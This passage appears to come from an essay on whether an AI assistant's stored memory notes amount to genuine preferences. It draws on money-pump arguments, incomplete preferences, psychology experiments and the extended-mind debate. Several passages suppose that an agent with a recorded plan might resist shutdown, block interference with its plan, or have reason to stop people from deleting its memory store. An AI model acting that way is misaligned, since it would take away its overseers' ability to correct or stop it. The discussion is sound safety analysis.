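
All twenty pairs included the same authoritarian agent, and the experimenters supplied the personas. Since every agent had the same weights, the experiment could not show whether any preference was in the weights. It does show that notes can preserve much of a character first set by a prompt.

### Records have causes

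A defender of the user's conclusion can point out that the assistant wrote the January note itself. Its memory store was empty then, so what it wrote came from its weights, the prompt, the conversation and chance. If nearly every fresh copy would have written the same note, the note is evidence about the weights, and so, indirectly, is the behaviour that follows from it. The assistant may also choose which notes to keep, revise or delete. Over many sessions, those choices could make the store a better guide to its leanings than any single answer.

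This is a good argument, and the likelihood ratio shows how strong it is. Suppose an assistant with a real leaning towards slow releases would write the note in favour of them 95% of the time, and one without it 50% of the time. Reading that note should raise a starting probability of 0.5 to about 0.66. If the assistant then repeats the note in ten later sessions, the probability should hardly change, because it would probably repeat the note with or without the leaning. The useful evidence comes from how the note was first written, and a single note is only one sample of that.

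There is some evidence that fresh copies of a model fill an empty memory in similar ways. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models a memory they could write to and told them they could do what they wanted. Each model had three separate runs of ten cycles, and Szeider sorted the results into three patterns. In every run, GPT-5 and o3 organised projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 developed philosophical ideas about its own nature. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 varied from run to run.

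If the three patterns were equally likely and each run fell into one at random, a model would show the same pattern in all three runs one time in nine. Three of the six models did, which is more than we would expect from chance, but three runs per model is a small sample. The runs also shared a prompt and used low temperatures, which can make copies of a model behave alike, although Grok 4 showed all three patterns at temperature zero.

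Copies can also write the same note because they are in the same circumstances. Instructions quoted in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) tell a deployed agent to record "opinions" and "lessons learned" in its long-term memory, so such an agent would probably record opinions whatever its leanings. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote notes after a chat in which the user had made a passing remark. The remark's theme appeared in 78% to 100% of the notes, compared with 0% to 5% after the same chat without the remark. A researcher who saw only the notes might mistake the user's theme for a concern the models shared.

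Luck can also produce a record. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes a way to isolate its effect. The researchers script a decision of known quality, assign its outcome at random, and have a model write a lasting lesson from the result. Later sessions of the same model get the same evidence and differ only in the lesson they read. If the coding assistant's note had come from one Friday release that happened to fail, this design could show how much of the assistant's later caution was due to that chance failure.

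To test whether a stored preference comes from the weights, a researcher could start 100 copies with empty stores, give them ordinary release work without asking for an opinion, and count how many write a note in favour of slow releases. The researcher would then repeat this with different users, different wording and no instruction to record opinions. If most copies still write such a note, it probably reflects a leaning in the weights.

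Testing how the weights affect which notes the copies keep requires a separate experiment. The researcher could give 50 copies a note favouring slow releases and another 50 a note favouring weekly ones, then let them all work and manage their memory stores for thirty sessions. If 90 of the stores end up favouring slow releases, the weights have had more influence than the starting notes. If the stores stay evenly split as they began, the copies have mostly preserved what they were given. Both groups must do the same work, and that work must not favour slow releases. Otherwise, the stores could converge because the copies had learned the same lesson from experience.

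Even a clear result would apply only to the model that wrote the notes, and a memory store can remain in use after developers replace that model. If the company had installed a new model in February, the January note would be evidence about the old model's weights. The new model would have repeated the note in March, but it might never have written such a note itself.

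## Can remembering past choices stand in for settled preferences?

An agent with a memory store that lists the offers it has turned down can avoid wasteful reversals even when it has no settled preference between the options. Grace argues that the waste caused by inconsistent preferences pushes agents toward consistency, but an agent that prevents the waste by keeping a record has less need of a consistent ranking.

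### Paying to end up where you started

A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which trades were coming. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a dean who offers a candidate three contracts in 1955. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each switch. Her preferences run in a circle, so after three switches the candidate has her original contract again and has lost $60.

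A candidate who thinks ahead can escape this version. She sees that the last switch would only bring her back to the full professorship with less money, so she stops at the assistant post. Gustafsson therefore changes the order. The dean first offers her the full professorship at once for $20. If she refuses, he offers the associate post, and if she refuses that, she may choose freely between the assistant post and the full professorship. Working backwards, she sees that she would take the assistant post at the end, so the middle choice is between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. The first choice is then between associate and the full professorship minus $20, so she pays. She could have had the full professorship for free by refusing both offers and choosing it at the end.

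### From lost money to AI goals

An agent maximises expected utility if we can give every outcome o a number u(o) such that the agent always prefers the option with the highest average,

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o under option X. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent this way exactly when its preferences satisfy four conditions. Completeness means that the agent can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circles like the candidate's. Independence and continuity concern how preferences between options carry over to gambles that include them.

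The argument about AI then runs as follows. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to end up with something worse than it could have had. Sufficiently advanced agents will avoid that, so they will maximise expected utility. Such agents will probably look goal-directed, gather resources, and resist people who try to shut them down or change their goals.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem establishes the opening step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Other theorems that people cite either concern an agent's beliefs, not its preferences, or assume completeness from the start. Only money-pump arguments connect the four conditions to losses, and they depend on further assumptions that may be false. In the discussion below the post, a critic proves that an agent that can't be money-pumped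 can't have circular preferences like the candidate's. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it doesn't address completeness.

### Two options that an agent cannot rank

An agent that has to choose between two options can still have incomplete preferences. Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot as soon as you add a dollar to it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this second kind a preferential gap, and it makes preferences incomplete. Utilities fitted to a model's choices, as in *Utility Engineering*, can't represent these gaps because they place every outcome on one scale.

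Now suppose the coding assistant has a gap in its preferences and is managing the launch of the payment page. Plan A is to launch in two weeks with full testing, and Plan B is to launch on Friday with less testing. A-minus is the same as A, except that the team pays a $500 rebooking fee. The assistant prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of the others.

1. The team has booked A. A contractor offers to switch to B, and the assistant has no reason to refuse, so it accepts.
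2. In a later session, the contractor offers to go back to the two-week plan for $500, which is A-minus. The assistant again has no reason to refuse, and it accepts.

The team now has its original plan and $500 less. This outcome wasn't inevitable, because if the assistant tosses a coin for each offer, it accepts both a quarter of the time.

### The same trades with a record

Thornley proposes that an agent should never take an option it likes less than one it earlier turned down. Under this rule, the assistant may still switch from A to B, and the software then records that it turned down A. When the contractor offers A-minus, the assistant sees from the record that it gave up the same plan without the fee, so it refuses and keeps B. It has no preference between B and A-minus, so by its own preferences it loses nothing by refusing.

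Suppose somebody empties the store between the two offers. The assistant now sees a Friday launch, an offer of a two-week launch for $500, and no sign that the two-week launch was ever free. It still has the rule but no record to apply it to, so it tosses a coin again.

A false record is worse than an empty one. Let B-plus be a Friday launch with a small discount, which the assistant prefers to B but cannot rank against A-minus. If someone replaces the true entry with a note that the assistant turned down B-plus, the rule forbids it to stay with B and pushes it into A-minus every time. Assuming that it accepts the first switch half the time, the chances are:

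| Store at the second offer | Accepts the second switch | Ends with A-minus |
|---|---|---|
| True record of turning down A | 0% | 0% |
| Empty | 50% | 25% |
| False record of turning down B-plus | 100% | 50% |

The assistant has the same weights in all three rows. An agent with no record could avoid the loss in other ways, but each has a drawback. It could refuse every switch to an option it does not strictly prefer. It would then keep A, but would miss out if it could later have exchanged B for a two-week launch with a discount. Or it could always choose Friday over any two-week plan, but that would in effect rank B highest and remove the gap. As long as the assistant keeps the gap and keeps trading, the record is what protects it from the loss.

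For the rule to work, the record must also describe the option that the assistant gave up, in enough detail to compare it with a new offer. A note such as "launch moved to Friday" would not help, because it leaves that option out. Memory systems that store summaries may well lose the detail about the fee.

Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the rule now forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But C would then also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have given up A for two worse options.

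### Is a rejected offer a sunk cost?

Gustafsson, writing before Thornley's post, considers and rejects the idea that past choices should restrict later ones. Once the assistant holds B, plan A is no longer available. In his view, the fact that it could once have had A is a sunk cost, and only its preferences between the remaining options should count. This follows from a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rationality of a choice does not depend on parts of the decision that the agent can no longer reach.

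An agent that accepts this principle can protect itself by refusing the first switch, from A to B, because switching could leave it with A-minus and cannot leave it with anything better than A. Gustafsson builds a series of offers that exploits even this agent, using B-minus, which is slightly worse than B, and A-minus-minus, which is slightly worse than A-minus.

| Offer | Take this and stop | Or refuse |
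|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-minus | Go to offer 2 |
| 2 | A-minus-minus | Go to offer 3 |
| 3 | B | Go to offer 4 |
| 4 | B-minus | Keep A |

An agent that ignores its past might take either option at offer 4. At offer 3 it would take B, because going on could lead to B-minus but not to anything it prefers to B. At offer 2 it might take A-minus-minus or go on to B. So at offer 1 it takes A-minus, because refusing could lead to A-minus-minus but not to anything it prefers to A-minus. It ends up with A-minus, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

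Memory breaks this chain at the last offer, because an agent that remembers refusing B and follows Thornley's rule will not take B-minus. Thornley extends the rule, under the name Caprice, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a post by the AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell. The extended rule also has the agent refuse to settle for anything worse than an option it can still reach. An agent that follows both parts ends with A or B and never pays. An agent that expects to have forgotten its refusals by offer 4 still pays, and does so in advance because of what it will forget.

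*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question posted on a rationalist forum, concludes that Decision-Tree Separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. That is slightly too strong, because an agent could remember the options it refused and regard them as irrelevant. But that agent would behave like one without memory, so its memories would not protect it from a money pump.

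Whether rejected offers are sunk costs depends on how the agent uses them. People commit the sunk-cost fallacy when they let past spending override what they now prefer, such as by sitting through a film they hate because they bought a ticket. Thornley's agent uses the past only to break ties. The candidate with circular preferences could also use memory to escape the dean, by making a plan and sticking to it, but at some point she would have to choose something she likes less than the alternative. Memory can therefore substitute for completeness without making an agent act against its preferences, but it can't do the same for transitivity. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced agents will do, so an agent that gains from consulting its record may do so even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

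### Pressure to fill the gaps in advance

Wentworth argued in 2019 that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not lose anything. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argue against that view. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and accept a swap only if both prefer the new topping. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but John likes anchovy least of the three and David likes it most, so as a pair they have gaps between anchovy and the other two. They refuse to go from mushroom to anchovy because John objects, and from anchovy to pepperoni because David does. They can therefore be stuck with mushroom even when two swaps would bring them pepperoni.

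John and David would both gain from a deal made beforehand. Suppose that on 40 evenings they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on another 60 they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. Without a deal, they refuse every time. Under the deal, John stops objecting to anchovy, and David accepts pepperoni with a probability of two in three. On average, they end up with 40 fewer mushroom pizzas, 40 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit to more complete ones, and that only agents that already maximise utility lack this incentive.

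Thornley replies that the losses come from the veto. An agent that follows Caprice and knows that anchovy can lead to pepperoni accepts the first swap and gets the pepperoni without any deal. If it doesn't know this, it can't tell that it missed anything, so the miss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answers that real agents are usually between these two cases, because they think ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley extends the rule to cover such agents. The agent treats each choice as a gamble over what may follow, and refuses any gamble if it prefers another available one.

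Thornley's argument is the stronger one about the agent's own motives. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is more convincing when someone else sets the preferences. Their agents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the deal, which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge is odd. This makes more sense if a designer or a training process chooses the preferences of an agent that will not think ahead. Thornley grants that training may push this way, but the push depends on the mix of offers. If an improved A and an improved B are equally likely to become available later, an agent that commits to A or to B is just as likely to miss the improvement as it would be otherwise.

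The deal also has to be stored somewhere. If John and David are parts of one AI agent and the agreement is an entry in its memory store, deleting the entry brings back the veto, so the preferences would be complete only as long as the record lasted. A commitment made through training would survive the deletion.

### Does the record end up completing the ranking?

Every refusal the assistant records limits its later choices. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that the Caprice rule therefore completes an agent's preferences gradually. Thornley concedes that this could happen once the agent has faced a wide enough range of choices, though that might take a very long time. He also concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences seems to have no particular reason to preserve them.

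In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) shows that this process has limits. He defines a rule much like Thornley's and proves that agents with gaps can follow it, even under uncertainty, without choosing a plan that is worse by their own preferences than another available plan. When the agent gets unexpected offers of options it already knew about, its choices stay as arbitrary as they were at the start. When new options appear, its record of past choices can settle some choices. But if the options fall into groups that the agent cannot compare with one another, the set it chooses from arbitrarily always includes at least one option from each group. This last result assumes that comparability is transitive and that chance events play no part.

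Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it is walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it preferred hay. Wentworth tentatively objects that such an agent in effect completes its preferences at the first moment, when it somehow picks a plan. From then on, it behaves as if it had a full ranking that favoured that plan.

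The disagreement matters because Thornley hopes to use preference gaps for safety. He wants to build agents that have no preference between being shut down and carrying on, so that they would not give anything up to influence which happens. Wentworth worries that if such an agent happened to pick a plan in which nobody shuts it down, it would then stop people from interfering with the plan. Petersen is right that the mule's path reveals no ranking, but Wentworth's point is more urgent for an engineer who needs to interfere with the agent's plan. The situation is the same in Shkolnikov's game, where a randomly sampled option, once recorded, governed nearly everything the model said afterwards.

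### Counting the past as part of the outcome

Another reply denies that the agent with a record lacks a ranking. The assistant refused A-minus after giving up A, so perhaps it simply ranks B above "A-minus when it could have kept A". If outcomes include the whole history, Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises something becomes easy to prove. Give the value 1 to the history h that the agent actually produces and 0 to every other:

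u(h) = 1 if the agent produces h, and 0 otherwise

The agent maximises this function whatever it does, as do a thermostat and the candidate who keeps paying the dean. Gustafsson rejects this move because it would make every pattern of choices rational. He allows us to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he argues that nobody who has A-minus can rationally care whether they could have kept A. The move also weakens the argument about AI, because we can no longer infer from utility maximisation that an agent will gather resources or resist shutdown.

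Whether a utility function fits an assistant is a meaningful question only if we fix in advance what counts as an outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, 2024) assigns values to the state of the world at one final time. If outcomes are defined this way, no utility function fits the assistant with gaps in its preferences. In 100 sessions with a record of turning down A, it never exchanges B for A-minus. In 100 fresh sessions with the same two possible final states, it makes the exchange about 50 times. It still does so about 50 times if the fee is raised to $600, whereas an indifferent assistant would refuse the higher fee every time.

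A single run would not reveal this because, as another commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* points out, a utility maximiser could have produced any one sequence of actions. An observer who watches the assistant avoid every losing trade for a year cannot tell whether it has a complete ranking or has gaps and a good list of refusals. Telling these apart requires a deletion test, repeated with small changes to the options. Coherence that depends on memory therefore does not prove that an agent chooses according to a single ranking.

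The agent with gaps in its preferences may still pursue ends very effectively. The assistant prefers A to A-minus in every session, and it may prefer any launch to a cancelled one. With its list, it will refuse bad offers, keep to whichever plan it picked and work around obstacles for months, even though its choice between the two plans began as a coin toss. It could even have a reason to stop people from emptying its memory store, since in Gustafsson's series of offers the agent that pays is the one that expects to forget.

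## Do people depend on records too, and are their goals less real for it?

Psychologists have tested how far people are consistent because they know what they want. They have given participants arbitrary numbers as starting points, misled them about what they chose, and studied patients who could not remember choosing. Their work bears on whether an agent that stays consistent by consulting a list of its past choices is as poor an imitation of a person as it can seem.

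### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students to price six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay for each one. A random draw determined which answer counted, so either could lead to a real purchase.

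Students whose digits were in the top fifth were willing to pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth $16. Yet the students' prices were in a sensible order, with more than 95% valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the lesser one.

Another experiment used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After 132 participants had listened to a 30-second high-pitched scream, the researchers asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises lasting 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, in similar proportions, and the gap between the groups had not closed after nine rounds.

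The first number also continued to affect people's prices after they were given later ones. In a further experiment, 44 students heard three different noises, with hypothetical offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising or falling order. By the third noise, those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 asked for 45, even though the latest offer was 10 cents for the first group and 90 for the second.

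Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often have a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact value. Suppose a shopper would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If something leads her to agree to pay $25 for the average bottle, she will then pay at least $25 for the rare one, and her later prices will be consistent with that one. They point out that someone who remembered all her choices and accepted transitivity would never violate it, whether or not she had any preferences to begin with. The coding assistant does something similar with its list of rejected offers.

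The arbitrariness has limits, though. In a version with 90 students, the starting number changed the price they put on a noise but not how they ranked its annoyance against other nuisances, such as missing a bus. Their dislike of the noise seems to have been fairly stable, and only its conversion into money was arbitrary. The language models in the earlier experiments on preferences show a similar pattern, with a stable broad order and unstable exchange rates.

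Later researchers have disagreed about the size of the initial effect. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with simple lotteries. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021), a meta-analysis, found a moderate effect overall. The original experiments show that orderly choices can grow from an arbitrary start, which supports the borrowing view. They don't show that people consulted a memory of that start each time, because they had no equivalent of a deletion test, in which participants would be made to forget their first price.

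### A swap test on people

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, came closer to changing the record itself. They showed 40 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants then rated both faces. Afterwards, they chose again from all 15 pairs, with no tricks.

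Participants detected about a third of the swaps, even counting suspicions they mentioned only after the experiment. Many who missed a swap explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The table shows how often they picked their original choice the second time.

| First round | Picked the same face again |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93.3% |
| Swap, all cases | 56.6% |
| Swap, detected | 82.5% |
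| Swap, not detected | 43.8% |

After an undetected swap, participants were more likely than not to choose the face they had originally rejected. The effect also appeared at the end, when they rated the faces one at a time. On a ten-point scale, the originally chosen face scored 1.2 points higher than the rejected one on normal trials, but only 0.2 points higher after a swap.

The gap between detected and undetected swaps is hard to interpret, because participants who strongly prefer a face are both more likely to notice the swap and more likely to stick with their choice. Comparing all swapped trials with all normal ones avoids this problem, since the experimenters assigned the swaps at random. But it doesn't show what caused the difference, because participants not only had a false record of their choice but had also held the swapped face, looked at it for longer and argued in its favour.

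*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results for jam and tea. Participants chose between two samples, and the researchers secretly switched the contents before participants tasted or smelled their choice again and explained it. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple jam and bitter grapefruit.

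Failing a swap test once shows that a record can change a preference, but it doesn't show that there was no preference before. Suppose the coding assistant's user replaced its note with one in favour of weekly releases, and the assistant then recommended weekly releases and gave reasons for them. She might well conclude that it had never really preferred slow ones. By that standard, many of Johansson's participants had no real preference between the faces. But they chose the same face 93.3% of the time when nobody interfered, so it would be more accurate to call their preferences weak.

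### Choosing, forgetting and still preferring

Studying people with amnesia comes closer to a deletion test. In *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction*, Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) studied 12 patients who had great difficulty forming new memories that they could consciously recall, and 12 people of similar age and education without amnesia. Each participant ranked 15 art prints from most to least liked, then chose between two pairs of them, one ranked 4th and 10th and the other 6th and 12th, and finally ranked all the prints again.

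People often come to rate what they chose more highly and what they rejected less highly. The researchers measured this spread as the rise of the chosen prints in the rankings minus the change for the rejected ones. The spread was 2.33 places for the patients and 1.98 for the comparison group, and it was close to zero for matching prints from a set in which nobody had made a choice.

The patients did not remember what they had chosen. When they recognised a print from the choice, they correctly identified whether they had picked or rejected it 44% of the time, which is about chance, compared with 91% for the other group. This appears to be change without recall that lasted until later in the same session, as if the choice had altered something like the patients' weights without leaving a record. Lieberman and colleagues also acknowledge that the change could have happened at the moment of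 choosing, while the patients still had the choice in mind.

### A flaw in the amnesia result

In 2010, Chen and Risen identified a more serious problem, which affects many studies of this type. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, explain it with a simulation. Ratings are noisy, so two items with the same rating may not be equally liked, and a choice between them carries information about which one the person really prefers. The spread is

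S = (R₂(chosen) − R₁(chosen)) − (R₂(rejected) − R₁(rejected))

where R₁ is the first rating and R₂ the second. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a woman's true liking is 7.4 for print A and 6.6 for print B, but she happens to rate both at 7. If she then chooses A, her second ratings will on average be 7.4 and 6.6, and the spread will be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, although her liking has not changed at all. If she chooses A only 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48.

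Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment 10,000 times with fixed preferences and still found the pattern that psychologists had taken as evidence that preferences change. They note that the problem affects rankings, which Lieberman and colleagues used, as much as ratings. Patients and healthy people could therefore show the same spread without any change in their preferences, in which case memory would be irrelevant to the result.

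One remedy is to compare the usual order (rate, choose, rate) with a control in which people rate everything twice before choosing. A spread in the control cannot come from the choice, because people have not chosen yet. *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017) used this control with holiday destinations, and its participants included 12 patients with mild cognitive impairment that mainly affected memory.

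The patients showed a large spread in the usual order, as Lieberman's had. For choices they had forgotten, though, the spread was no larger than in the control. Both the patients and the healthy participants showed a real change only for choices they remembered. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study from the same group, had also linked the change to memory of the choice.

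This is the better-controlled evidence, and it reverses the apparent lesson of the amnesia study. But it isn't conclusive, because Chammat's patients had milder memory problems than Lieberman's, and a group of 12 cannot rule out a small effect of forgotten choices. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, also argue that Chen and Risen's proof is mathematically incorrect as stated, and note that spreads occur even in designs that should be free of the flaw. In a meta-analysis of such designs, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman conclude that choices do change preferences. The dispute is therefore now more about whether choices can change preferences without memory than about whether they change preferences at all.

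The other evidence on memory points mostly in the same direction. In the experiment in *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings*, people who misremembered their first choice were much more likely to reverse it later. Remembering a choice may have kept it stable, or people may both forget and reverse the choices they care least about. A study reported in PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* found that people still rated a holiday destination more highly three years after choosing it, but only if they, rather than a computer, had made the choice. The three-year gap does not show that they had forgotten choosing it. Chammat and colleagues also criticise a similar long-term study because the delay between rating and choosing was much longer in its control condition.

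People also get some of their consistency from records of what they chose, at least where their preferences are weak. But a person's brain changes as she acts, so someone who has spent ten years arguing for careful releases may keep the habit after forgetting the individual arguments. The coding assistant's experience since January has changed only its stored notes, so it could not keep such a habit after losing them.

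### Otto and his notebook

Few people would call a woman's goals unreal because she would lose them along with her memory. Her memory is in her head rather than in a file like the assistant's, but the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that this difference need not matter.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes things down in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what Inga's memory does for her. They argue that if we would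 call a process mental when it happens inside the head, we should also call it mental when it plays the same role outside.

They don't think that every book on a shelf is part of its owner's mind. They list four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts on a matter it covers without consulting it.
2. The information is available to him directly and without difficulty.
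3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

The coding assistant's memory easily meets the first condition if its software loads the same file at the start of every session. Otto could leave his notebook behind, but the assistant cannot start work without the file. A memory store that has to be searched is less dependable, because whether the software finds the note about slow releases can depend on how the user words her question. The assistant might then have the preference with one phrasing and not with another.

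On the second condition, the model can use a note immediately when it is in the context. But the note may not get there, because a search may miss it or a summary may already have dropped it.

Acceptance depends on the model and the subject. Shkolnikov's models nearly always accepted a recorded choice, while GPT-4o usually gave way to contrary advice. Acceptance means something more like trusting an entry by default. It can't require ignoring all contrary advice, since Inga would also doubt her memory if a passer-by told her that the museum had moved. Who is named as the source of an entry also matters, as it did when Gemma saw an answer credited to another model. Someone who found Otto's notebook in the street would have no reason to take its entries as their own beliefs.

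The last condition separates notes the assistant wrote from notes that something else put there. Notes that software extracts from a conversation may fail it, since they can state beliefs the assistant never expressed. A note planted by a hacker fails it completely. Clark and Chalmers themselves doubt that the condition is necessary, because people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or tampering with their memories. Johansson's results give that doubt some support, since many participants went on to prefer a face they had been handed but had never chosen.

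The argument is mainly about beliefs, and it takes more for a record to count as a goal than as a belief about an address. Clark and Chalmers suggest in passing that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might be a case of extended desire. The note about releases would count as a desire only if it functioned as a stable goal, and loading it reliably does not ensure that.

### Is the notebook part of the mind or a tool for it?

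In *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers mistake something that thinking depends on for a part of thinking. In an air conditioner, liquid coolant evaporates inside a coil connected to a compressor and ducts, but that connection does not make the evaporation spread to the ducts. Adams and Aizawa argue that Otto's thinking likewise depends on the notebook without taking place in it.

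They also argue that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while ink on paper means something only because readers agree on how to use it. The assistant's note is an English sentence, so its meaning depends on that agreement, as the meaning of Otto's does. But whether anything inside a language model has meaning of its own is also disputed, so someone who rejects the stored goal for this reason may have to reject goals in the weights too.

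Robert Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), argues that we can explain everything about Otto by describing a mind that makes heavy use of a tool. He also points to specific differences between notebooks and human memory. People who have learned to pair one word with another find it harder to learn a new partner for the first, and they remember material better when they produced the connection themselves. Otto's notebook shows neither effect. He can easily cross out an address and write a new one. Rupert thinks that psychology, if it is to discover general laws of memory, gains little by putting Otto's notebook and Inga's brain in the same category.

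This has a counterpart in AI. Somebody can completely rewrite a note in a moment, as Otto can with an address, but nobody can remove a tendency in the weights by deleting a line of text. If researchers study the two as a single thing called "the agent's goals", many of their findings will apply to only one of them.

In later work, Rupert ties a mind to the integrated set of capacities that persists over time and contributes to many different tasks. For a person, that excludes most notebooks from the mind. This test is harder to apply to the assistant, because its parts last for different lengths of time. The model contributes to everything the assistant does, but the company may replace it in February and keep the store, so the store would persist and the model would not. The new model would then be rather like a stranger who has inherited Otto's notebook and trusts every page.

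### Keeping a plan because you made it

Much of what looks suspicious in the assistant is ordinary in people who make plans. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are more than strong desires. He imagines that he can stop at one of two equally attractive bookshops on the way home, so he has to just pick one. Once he intends to visit one, he stops comparing them, works out the route and tells other people where he will be.

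In his account, a plan does at least three things. It raises further questions, such as which bus to take. It rules out options that don't fit, such as agreeing to meet a friend across town at the same time. And it resists reconsideration, so the person does not weigh the bookshops again at every corner. People need plans to work this way because they have limited time to deliberate and must coordinate with others and with their own later selves. The stability comes from keeping the plan and does not require a stronger desire when the plan was made.

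On this view, a goal can be perfectly good even if it began with something like a coin toss. The assistant could not rank the two-week launch against the Friday launch, so it picked one and kept to it, which is roughly what Bratman does on his way home. It would have forgotten its choice without its list, but that is no objection, since a person who forgot her decision would also have to decide again.

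Keeping a plan takes more than repeating it, however. Bratman's planner reconsiders when there is good reason to, so an assistant that insists on slow releases after learning that they are driving customers away is not showing this kind of commitment. Neither is one that recites the policy and then promises the manager a Friday launch. The experiments suggest that a record helps a system repeat a plan more than it helps the system follow the plan or reconsider it for good reason. GPT-4o contradicted itself in most of the long guessing games even when the researchers named the object at every step.

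Bratman also warns against bootstrapping. If you had no reason to do something before you decided to do it, the decision cannot by itself create one and make the action sensible. So the January note may give the assistant a reason not to argue about release schedules every morning, but it is not evidence that slow releases are better. Gemma made this mistake when it became more confident in an answer merely because it could see that it had given that answer. People seem prone to the same mistake. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes people as inferring their preferences from their choices, even when the evidence about what they chose is false.

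### Beliefs and desires in a text file

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that language agents have beliefs and desires, largely in the text their software stores. They compare the language model to a cerebral cortex that does most of the agent's processing. Files hold the agent's observations, plans and aims as ordinary sentences, which the model reads to work out what to do next.

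Their main example is a simulated town that Park and colleagues built and described in *Generative Agents* (2023). The researchers gave Isabella, a café owner, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited other characters, who passed the news on, and several turned up at the right time. The case for saying she has desires is that the text of this intention, together with her stored beliefs, explains her behaviour in the way that a person's desires explain theirs. If the researchers had given her a different intention, she would have done something else.

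Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this makes such agents safer than systems whose goals come only from training. Developers can state a goal in plain language and read the agent's plans instead of guessing at them from millions of numbers.

Even if their account of desire is right, the file may be incomplete. The model interprets the file's sentences, and its own leanings affect how it does so. In *The Quine Test*, models' ordinary descriptions of themselves left out much of what shaped their choices. If the assistant's file records only that releases must be well tested, it doesn't show how the assistant treats a colleague who gets in the way.

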